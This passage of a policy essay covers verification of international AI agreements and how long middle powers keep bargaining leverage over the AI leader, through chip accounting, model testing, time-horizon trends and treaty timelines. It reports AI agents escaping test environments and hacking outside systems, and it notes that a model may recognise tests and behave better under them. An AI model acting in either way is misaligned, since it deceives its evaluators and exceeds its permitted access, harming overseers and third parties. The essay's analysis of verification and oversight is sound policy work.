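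The logs come from the company's own software, and a government determined to cheat could order the company to falsify them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) therefore proposes devices on every cable that carries data into or out of a data centre:

1. Each device computes a hash of the data that passes through. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data, and nobody can work backwards from it to the content.
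2. The inspectors store the hashes.
3. Later, they choose some of them and demand the original data.
4. The operator sends the data to a secure facility, which confirms that it matches the hashes and checks it against the agreed rules without showing it to the inspectors.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes another design, which can also repeat a random sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the same results. Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Sampling limits how much work has to be repeated. If one in a thousand of the operator's records is false, checking 3,000 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record.

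The leader will worry about what leaks out of the checking facility. If a spy could smuggle out 1,000 bits a second, stealing a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years, but stealing a page describing a new training method would take less than half a minute. So this kind of inspection endangers the leader's ideas much more than its weights. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that AI makes this old arms control problem worse, because better AI helps inspectors both detect cheating and infer more secrets from what they see.

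Inspectors can more easily verify that a cluster only runs finished models than that it trains new ones within a limit. Serving customers mostly means exchanging text, while ordinary training requires the machines to keep exchanging updates to the weights. If each rack of chips could send only 10 megabytes a second, sending a full update to a trillion one-byte weights would take about 28 hours. Some newer training methods need much less communication, so such a cap would slow training without ruling it out. Lui (2026) warns in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* against relying mainly on checks that a cluster does no training, because checking the training itself is harder but would allow some of it to continue.

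None of this equipment is ready to deploy. According to *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum design, which uses devices that engineers can add to existing data centres. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a review by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The equipment would later let the data centres reopen.

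### Chips that report on themselves

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would build inspection into AI hardware. A small extra processor, sealed in with the AI chip, could confirm what the chip has done or stop it from breaking a rule. In *Part III* of their study of these devices, Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain what it would take for rival states to trust the devices.

The main fear is a hidden flaw that only the designer knows about. People have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Rival blocs could design the processor together and justify each choice to one another. Or each could build its own processor, with every instruction passing through both and the device locking if their results differ. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% of the chip's price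 to 10%.

Inspectors would also watch the factories and take some finished devices apart. If they examine one device in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. They would almost certainly detect a batch of 10,000, which might be enough for a secret training cluster. But a spy who wants to copy a finished model out of the system may need only one compromised device, and inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of finding it.

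Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could spread fairly quickly and strong assurance would come later. Until then, somebody would have to keep track of the many powerful chips that don't have the processor.

### Proving that nothing is hidden

According to Lifland, a company or state could evade almost any limit on AI development by doing the forbidden work on compute that auditors don't know about. This applies even to rules that never mention compute. For example, if a company must wait three months before using a new model internally, auditors have to make sure none of its machines is running the model early.

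Inspectors can compare the number of chips the factories made with the number at known sites, look for unexplained electricity use, and interview staff. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies may find what inspectors miss. Nobody can prove that there is no secret cluster, so governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept.

In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on how many inspections a complete nuclear test ban should allow. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so verifying the ban required visits to suspicious sites. Daley recounts that the Soviet Union offered three visits a year and the United States wanted seven. Suppose there were 40 suspicious tremors a year and one was a bomb. Three visits chosen at random would find it 7.5% of the time, and seven would find it 17.5% of the time. Neither number came close to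 guaranteeing detection, and both governments had chosen theirs on political grounds. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

In 2024, Katzke and Futerman were more hopeful about inspecting AI. They expected a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy, and they noted that inspection has worked in such conditions in the past. That separation now seems doubtful, because the leading developers train their most capable models on the same kinds of chips that serve their customers. This overlap is why auditors would need such detailed records.

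### Testing how a model will behave

An inspector with access to a model can ask it to plan a cyberattack, give it a chance to disobey or offer it a way out of its test environment. A hash of the weights shows whether the model in use is the one that was tested. These tests reveal a good deal about common behaviour but little about rare behaviour. If a model passes 3,000 random tests without a failure, the inspector can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in a thousand, but a model that handles a million requests a day could still fail hundreds of times a day.

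Even that conclusion assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. A capable model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) argues that our ability to check AI is falling behind what AI can do. Taylor, who set up the American government's centre for AI standards and now runs an AI company, wants public, standardised tests. Testing can be dangerous, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta systems hacked outside companies while being tested in the summer of 2026. A developer's own report cannot replace an outside check, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that an internationally accepted way to check developers' claims could reduce tension between countries if it protected their secrets.

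### The dispute over perplexity

Inspection would be easier if a single number measured a model's capability. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. The Next Web (November 2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure.

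Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word (or piece of a word), assigns a probability to every possible next one. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the words that actually followed, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions. An inspector could measure perplexity on a text they chose, without learning how the developer trained the model.

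Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with the company's figures and an offer to collaborate. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. This training rewards a model for completing tasks, so it can make the model much more useful without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

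Kaplan's objections are serious for a binding limit, because a developer near the limit would want its model to look weak. It could train the model to predict ordinary text less confidently while keeping its other skills. Perplexity could still be one of several warning signs. If the perplexity of a developer's model fell suddenly, other countries would have reason to ask why, but they couldn't safely conclude from a steady figure that nothing had changed.

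### AI that refuses to attack other states

If it worked, Davidson's demand that superintelligence refuse to crush middle powers would produce a foreclosure guarantee. Among other steps, Patell and Guest say Washington could begin now on a modest version by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published rules for how models should behave.

Anyone could read those rules. To find out whether they had any effect, South Korean inspectors would need to confirm that the developer had trained the model to follow them, test whether it did, and check that the American armed forces were using the same version.

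This is very hard to verify because retraining takes so little compute, and chip accounting offers the least protection against it. Aarne and Petrie note that large-scale illegal development would require many compromised chips, while a few would be enough to break rules on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Someone with a hidden cluster far too small to produce a frontier model could therefore still remove the refusal from a stolen or secretly copied one.

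Inspectors would also have to repeat their work for each successor model. In Gan's scenario, the fastest progress lasts about three months, so an annual inspection could miss the most important models. If AI systems had designed a successor's training, human inspectors might not understand it well enough to tell whether it preserved the rule.

The leader could also expel the inspectors and retrain the model, or attack with missiles and drones that can be fired without an AI's cooperation. An AI that refuses to plan an invasion protects South Korea only if the leader's generals can't plan one without it.

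Armed forces are unlikely to welcome such inspections. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. CSET's *AI Verification* suggests a narrower approach, in which inspectors look for AI chips in a weapon and trace what the chips control. Later inspectors could then use hashes of the software to check whether anyone had changed it. Such an inspection might establish that AI couldn't fire a particular missile, but not that AI had played no part in choosing the target.

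A middle power could more realistically ask to see the rules that govern military models, to be notified of any change, and to test the models itself. It would learn something about the leader's intentions, and a sudden refusal to share the rules would be a warning.

### The inspection regime in Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), by Lifland, Dean, Larsen and others, combines many of these methods in a year-by-year scenario called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which they delay until 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the two countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction".

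Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the inspections would work:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, with auditors at the companies that design them and the factories that make them.
2. They locate existing chips, most of which are in data centres too large to hide. They trace the rest through sales records and expect to find 98.5% of the total.
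3. They move these chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each country's auditors can check the monitoring equipment.

The equipment would take one to two years to prepare. Because the governments don't trust each other, the plan assumes that each hides the remaining 1.5% of its chips and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The project calculates that gaining a decisive advantage this way would take more than a decade.

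Gan's model gives a similar result. A secret project with 1.5% of the compute would advance at about 12% of full speed, so work that takes 18 months at full speed would take about 12 years. This is weak confirmation, since Gan took several numbers from the same group. The result also depends heavily on how much compute stays hidden. With 10%, the project would need less than five years.

One branch of the scenario assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of roughly 200 million worldwide. Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is higher than that. Inspectors would presumably find many of those chips, but the comparison suggests a hidden stock of the assumed size is quite possible. The covert project could also read everyone else's research, which Plan A makes public. Partly for this reason, Plan A favors progress from more chips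 over progress from better methods, since a small project can copy methods but not chips.

Chips and training methods may eventually improve enough for a university's computers to train a dangerous model. Astral Codex Ten expects this to take a few decades, after which no inspector could find every computer capable of training one.

The plan is presented as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", with no expectation that governments will carry it out as written. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, has already revised an estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it, according to Lawfare. The deal could also collapse after it is signed. Astral Codex Ten considers this the greatest danger of moving too slowly, and compares the American–Russian nuclear treaties, which lasted for decades, with the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. The plan therefore tries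 to achieve its main aims within a decade or two.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that no American president could do what Plan A requires. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, and courts would hear claims about property and constitutional rights. A president might therefore sincerely promise inspections to the weaker party and then lose in court, leaving it with a right it couldn't use.

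Others fear a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares this fear to Silicon Valley's habit of treating ordinary regulation as if it needed a world dictatorship. The fear seems exaggerated for a system that tracks data-centre chips, and Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt consumer hardware. A harder objection is that researchers may discover a way to train dangerous AI with far less compute. If that happened early, both governments could use it in secret, so an accurate register of large clusters would not reassure anyone.

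Under Plan A, middle powers would follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but would have almost no vote. Astral Codex Ten calls their inclusion a nice gesture but not strictly necessary. It also says the chipmakers are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Taiwan and South Korea might disagree, because the auditors would need to work in their factories. That gives them a reason to ask for their own inspectors at the whitesites before they agree to let anyone in.

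### Powers that already exist

Some weaker parties don't need a treaty to inspect the leader's models. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. It can also fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models...*, August 2026). The maximum for a company with a turnover of €40 billion would be €1.2 billion. These powers work well as a structural concession because the Commission doesn't need Washington's permission to use them, although the EU obtained them by legislating for its own market, not by bargaining.

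These inspection rights may soon face a serious test. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, says the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, Europe can examine a model that a company sells there but not the more dangerous one it is still developing. The Act doesn't cover military uses either.

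American states are adding their own rules. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois went further and became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

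These laws protect Americans first. South Korea can't order an audit in Illinois, and a fine of $1 million would hardly deter a developer that would gain a decisive lead by breaking the rules. But foreign governments can read whatever the companies must publish, and the audits will train people to examine frontier developers, which an international inspectorate would need to hire people to do.

### Inspection without the power to punish

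Even if nobody can punish a breach, inspectors can tell a weaker party about it while that party still has something to withhold. Suppose a secret American project needs twelve months to gain a decisive lead, and withholding Korean memory chips takes six months to hurt it. South Korea must then discover the project and decide what to do within six months. Inspections every three months would leave it at least three months to decide, while an annual inspection might come too late. If the project needed only six months, even immediate discovery would leave South Korea no time to decide.

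Inspection may also be enough by itself if both sides would rather hold back. Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint as long as it believes the other is restrained too. Inspectors can give each state that assurance. They can't help if the leader would prefer to win, and Daley accepts that a leader expecting a large and lasting advantage would have no incentive to allow monitoring.

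A warning can also do harm. Inspectors might mistake an ordinary research project for a breach, and a nuclear-armed rival that learned it was about to lose might consider an attack. For a middle power, the more likely danger is that its government spends months arguing about a worrying report. South Korea could reduce this risk by agreeing on its response beforehand. The treaty might require, for example, that memory shipments stop automatically if inspectors can't enter a site for two weeks. The leader would then know the consequence of shutting inspectors out, and South Korea wouldn't have to prove what was happening inside.

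## How long the leverage lasts

A treaty that stops Korean memory shipments when inspectors lose access protects South Korea only while the leader needs the memory. How long that will be depends on four clocks:

1. how far behind the leader its rivals are
2. how fast AI improves
3. how long the leader would need to replace what others supply
4. how soon its lead could become decisive

How far China trails the United States in AI matters even to the Netherlands, because Washington has the most reason to make concessions to its allies when it fears losing. But the Netherlands may have little time even if the lag is short. If AI improves quickly enough, a rival that stays six months behind can still become too far behind in capability to compete.

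### How far behind China is

On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models from any country have been about four months behind the best closed ones. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a four-month gap for China, citing Mozilla. The nine-month figure that Ahmed reported was a warning about where Chinese models might end up.

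Part of the disagreement is about how to measure China's lag. Suppose an American model scores 100 in January, another scores 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in September. The Chinese model has beaten the January model eight months after its release, but it still trails the July model, which is two months old. A straight line between the two American scores passes 105 in April, which makes the lag five months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers fitted lines of this kind because companies release models in jumps.

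Epoch AI puts the lag of open-weight models at four months, or 8 points on its index. But it also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. Either the frontier has risen faster in 2026 or the jumps between models distort one of the numbers.

The gap also varies by subject. In July 2026, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap had averaged 10–15% over the previous year. That same week, the British and American governments published a joint test of hacking ability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3, which a Council on Foreign Relations fellow called probably the most capable Chinese model, scored 32.2%, while the top American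 models averaged 76.2%. A government worried about military power should probably give the hacking results more weight.

These comparisons cover only released models. American companies use stronger ones internally, so the real American lead may be longer than the public one. China's position may also depend on American help. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee has a reason to stress this because it wants tougher measures against China, but if it is right, a successful crackdown would lengthen the lag. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how this dependence would affect the gap if American companies slowed down. China would then have less to copy, so it might not catch up as quickly as today's lag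 suggests.

### How fast AI improves

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, expresses their ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals to do software tasks and times them, then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate.

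Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to early 2025, it doubled every seven months on average. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

The faster pace changes what a lag means. If a rival follows the same path as the leader, then

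ratio of time horizons = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, the leader can do tasks about 1.8 times as long as a rival six months behind can. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the ratio is 3.2. When the leader reaches 27 hours, the rival would be at 15 hours in the first case and 8.5 in the second. The table shows the ratio for several of the lags mentioned above.

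| Lag | Ratio if horizons double every 7 months | Ratio if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 14 months | 4.0 | 14.8 |

So the gap can widen while the lag in months stays the same. To keep the ratio at 1.8 after the speed-up, a rival would have to cut its lag from six months to about three.

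The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A change of up to 10% would put the ratio for a six-month lag between about 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons themselves are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it did, the doubling time could change too.

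### Why task length is not power

Neither time horizons nor Epoch AI's index measures what a country can make others do. A model with three times the time horizon isn't three times as powerful, and task length is an uneven measure even of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier has risen in a straight line, so a constant lag in time means a constant gap in score.

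METR's tasks also differ from most work in that they come with clear instructions and an automatic test of success, and the people who set the human completion times are new to the project. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across the economy. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included work that needs judgement, such as designing new tests for AI, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. The newest models had still improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such tasks.

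Results from inside the companies are also mixed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compares the companies' own results with METR's trend, which extrapolates to a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times what OpenAI found on its own work and 177 times what Google found, which would put the real figures at about twelve and nine minutes. Naam's critics point out that some of the tasks employees set may have been impossible. Anthropic, which publishes less, may also be ahead of both companies.

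A longer time horizon also does not give a model the physical means to make things such as mirrors for lithography machines. A country's power depends on how many copies of a model it can run and on what else it has, including factories, weapons and allies. A rival with a weaker model and twice the industry might still be the stronger country for a while.

### How long it takes to replace a supplier

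The chip supply chain changes more slowly than AI models do. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production in late 2024. Micron broke ground on a memory plant in Idaho in 2022 and planned to make its first wafers there in 2027. Both companies already knew how to make the product, so four or five years is roughly how long it takes to copy a working factory in the United States. TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, Japan, went from groundbreaking to production in under three years.

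Replacing ASML would take much longer. The company delivered its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, and chipmakers began using the technology in volume only around 2019. China has been trying to build its own EUV machine under export controls. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more likely. The United States already has ASML's light-source factory, but it would still need the German optics.

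The leader could also stockpile chips, and an embargo would not take away the ones it already had. Suppose American computing power would otherwise double every year. If all new supplies stopped, the leader would have half the planned amount after one year and a quarter after two. Under the square-root rule in Gan's scenario, its research would run 29% slower than planned after one year and 50% slower after two. Because an embargo would take effect this slowly, threatening one would give little leverage in the last few months before a decisive lead.

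AI might shorten these times by helping engineers design machines and plan factories. It would be less able to speed up construction, the manufacture of precision parts and the months of adjustment before a new plant makes good chips. For the next few years, then, the Netherlands and South Korea are more likely to lose their leverage because the leader stops needing additional chips than because it finds another source of them.

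### A software intelligence explosion

The leader would need fewer new chips if AI could improve quickly using the chips the leader already has. In a software intelligence explosion, each better method lets the same chips do more AI research, and that research produces the next better method.

Whether this speeds up or slows down depends largely on a number usually written r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the one before. If r is higher, each takes less time, because the extra AI researchers more than make up for new ideas getting harder to find. Each doubling takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

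| r | Each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 18 years |
| 1 | The same time | 3 years and 4 months |
| 1.5 | 21% less time | 17 months |
| 2 | 29% less time | 13 months |

With r at 1.5, a rival six months behind would have a third of the leader's efficiency after six months, a sixth after a year and about 1/150 after eighteen months.

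This simple model assumes that AI does all the research, that r stays constant and that experiments never run short of chips. The last assumption is the most doubtful. New training methods need testing, often at large scale, and a million AI researchers would have to share the same computers. Better methods must also approach some limit. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) allowed for such limits and estimated a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

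A chip supplier's leverage depends on the disputed question of whether AI experiments need ever more computing power. If they do, an embargo can still slow the intelligence explosion, but if not, the leader could stop needing Dutch chipmaking machines before its next factory opens.

AI companies have already automated part of this research. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, but the company aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. METR studied Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's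 capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Mowshowitz notes that, on a simple extrapolation, AI will be improving itself without human help in less than a year. That extrapolation is much less certain than the doubling. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had more than one plausible reading. A company can also double its pace by automating the easy half of its work and then get stuck on the rest.

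### One country outgrowing the others

A lead could also become decisive through ordinary production. The United States accounts for about 26% of world output. If it grew at the same rate as everyone else, its share would stay there however rich it became. If AI and robots let it grow faster, its share would rise:

| American growth per year | Growth elsewhere | Years until the US has half of world output | Years until it has 90% |
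|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 4.5 | 14 |
| 100% | 3% | 1.6 | 5 |
| 30% | 20% | 13 | 41 |

Forethought's *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025) explains why the difference in growth might last. If robots can build more robots and AI can improve both itself and the robots, a bigger economy may grow faster than a smaller one. The country that starts ahead would then keep widening its lead without attacking anybody.

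The argument holds only if the leader keeps its technology to itself, finds enough energy, land and minerals, and is not stopped by other countries. If the rest of the world got good enough access to AI and robots to grow by 20% a year, the United States would need about thirteen years to reach half of world output instead of four and a half (last row of the table). Access would give other countries longer to negotiate, though it would not protect their share of output indefinitely.

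These timescales suggest that different kinds of leverage would run out at different times. After full automation, a software explosion could make the leader's AI far better within a year or two. The leader's economy would take longer to become dominant, because factories take time to build even when industry is growing quickly. Japan might therefore lose any influence over how American companies train their models while it still had industrial capacity that Washington wanted.

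### Doubts about a decisive lead

Coates, Winter-Levy and Lalwani, and several RAND researchers doubt that AI would overcome nuclear deterrence, and arithmetic supports them. Suppose a country has four submarines at sea and fifty mobile missile launchers, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has a 6% chance of destroying them all. Even at 99% each, at least one would survive about four times in ten, and a single submarine can destroy several cities. No government could test such an attack beforehand, and the defender could build more launchers, move them more often or add decoys.

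An AI breakthrough might make the weapons' chances of surviving less independent, for example by disabling the command system they all share. Missile defences could also intercept the few that survived. But the attacker would need to be almost certain of success, and Delaney's sceptical reader thought that other feared weapons, such as drone swarms, would face defences too.

If the sceptics are right, the United States could never dictate terms to China or Russia. It would continue to want allies, bases and trade, so weaker parties could still bargain in 2035, though probably for less. They would have reason to make their demands early, but waiting would not end their chance to bargain. A supplier whose leverage shrank by 10% a year, for example, would lose 27% of it by waiting three years.

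Nuclear deterrence does much less for countries without nuclear weapons. A surviving Chinese or Russian deterrent gives South Korea no leverage over the United States. Even Britain and France, which have nuclear weapons, could lose all influence over AI without anyone invading them.

A lead might also end because rivals catch up. The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted four years, and copying an AI model takes much less industry than copying a bomb. Copying would help China more than the Netherlands, which lacks the chips to run a stolen model, but a closer race would again give Washington a reason to bargain for Dutch help. The leader's willingness to bargain could therefore recover after a decline, but a government that had given up its factories or research programme in the meantime could not take advantage of it.

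### Why serious bargaining may start late

The period of leverage also has a beginning, because governments will not trade away anything valuable over AI until they think it matters. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht argues that most middle powers underestimate how fast AI is advancing. Under President Biden, the United States sorted countries into three tiers that determined how many advanced chips they could import. India was in the second tier, and EU members were split between tiers, which endangered their joint projects. Leicht found that top officials in the affected governments hardly reacted. The exception was the United Arab Emirates, which had money and energy to offer and helped persuade the Trump administration to drop the rules.

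Leicht doubts that a single shock will alert the other countries to the danger. Their economies would fall a little further behind each year, without any month's news being bad enough to change policy. Visits from the heads of AI companies can make things worse, because some European officials suspect them of exaggerating to sell a product. The American shutdown of foreign access in June 2026 came later and was closer to a shock than anything Leicht describes. It made dependence on American models obvious, but a government can notice that dependence without believing that a decisive lead is possible.

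The leader may also be slow to see what is at stake. If Washington regards AI mainly as an export industry, it will see little point in giving allies a veto over it. But a leader that underestimates AI may also undervalue what it gives away. A country that understood the stakes first could ask for a right that looks modest, such as inspecting data centres on its own soil, and get it in exchange for little. Once both sides understand the stakes, the weaker party will ask for more and the leader will be less willing to give it. The best time to bargain may therefore be just after one's own government starts taking AI seriously, even if the leader has not.

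### Estimates of the window and the pace of treaties

Few people have estimated how long the leverage will last. In an interview with the podcast High Variance, Leicht discussed why it may last "low single-digit years rather than decades". The takeoff models allow a rough check. If OpenAI had its automated researcher in March 2028 and a software explosion took another one to two years, the lead could become decisive between 2029 and 2030, two to four years from now. If Naam is right about how AI performs on real work, or if experiments need many more chips, it could easily take ten.

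Arms agreements have rarely moved that fast. Since nobody knows when the window will close, the last column of this table uses an assumed 15% chance that it closes each year.

| Agreement | From first talks to signature | From signature to entry into force | Chance that the window would still be open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 4 years 9 months | 2 months | 45% |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 2 years 6 months | 4 months | 63% |
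| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | 6 years | 6 months | 35% |
| START I, 1991 | 9 years 1 month | 3 years 4 months | 13% |
| New START, 2010 | 11 months | 10 months | 76% |

If the yearly risk of losing the leverage were 30%, which is closer to Leicht's view, a treaty completed as quickly as New START would have only a 54% chance of being finished in time. New START took 21 months. Over that period, AI time horizons that doubled every 3.6 months would grow about fiftyfold, so the rules might be outdated by the time negotiators signed them.

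The table probably understates the difficulty. It leaves out failed talks, and New START was quick partly because it replaced an existing treaty between the same two countries. But the final talks on the test ban took less than two weeks once both leaders wanted an agreement. Countries spent much of the time in these negotiations waiting for that political will, which a crisis can supply. Plan A likewise places its deal in 2029, after governments have come to take AI more seriously over several years.

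Weaker parties can also choose faster forms of agreement. Neither a contract for access to a model nor an escrow deposit needs a US Senate vote. A treaty can apply provisionally from the day governments sign it. Engineers can start fitting locks and monitoring devices during the talks if both sides accept that some of the work may be wasted.

A simple calculation gives the last safe date to start talks. If the lead will become decisive in 36 months and an embargo takes 6 months to hurt, the threat loses its force after 30 months. If the talks and ratification take 21 months and installing the equipment takes another 6, the weaker party has 3 months to begin. If the talks and ratification instead take as long as they did for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, it should have begun 10 months ago.

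### Signs that the window is narrowing

A government that can't predict when its leverage will end can still watch for signs that it is running out. Several of those listed below are visible from outside the leading companies.

| What to watch | A sign that time is running out | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's lag divided by the doubling time | It rises, even if the lag in months doesn't | About two doublings at a seven-month lag, up from one at the older pace |
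| How much AI speeds up AI research | The estimate keeps rising after most routine work is automatic | About two times at Anthropic, with wide uncertainty |
| Progress when chips are scarce | Models improve just as fast while growth in computing power slows | Hard to tell, since spending is still rising |
| Sources of chips and memory | New plants open in the leader's territory, or it builds up large stocks | Arizona is producing chips, but nobody else sells EUV machines |
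| Unreleased models | Companies keep their best systems private for longer | Leading companies already have stronger models than they sell |
| The leader's offers | It refuses terms it used to accept, or adds conditions to old ones | Washington cut off foreign access in June and restored it in July |

No single sign is conclusive. A company might keep a model private because it is unsafe or expensive to run, and a government might build chip plants because it fears an invasion of Taiwan. But if research keeps accelerating while the companies' need for new chips falls, Dutch and Korean officials should assume they have much less time than they would estimate from the number of machines on order.

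The evidence may also become harder to get. METR could publish its overall conclusion about Anthropic but not most of the facts behind it, because Anthropic thought those facts would help competitors. As AI research becomes more valuable, other companies will have the same reason to hide theirs. A weaker party that waits for clear public proof that the lead is becoming decisive may find that the leader has already stopped publishing the relevant figures.
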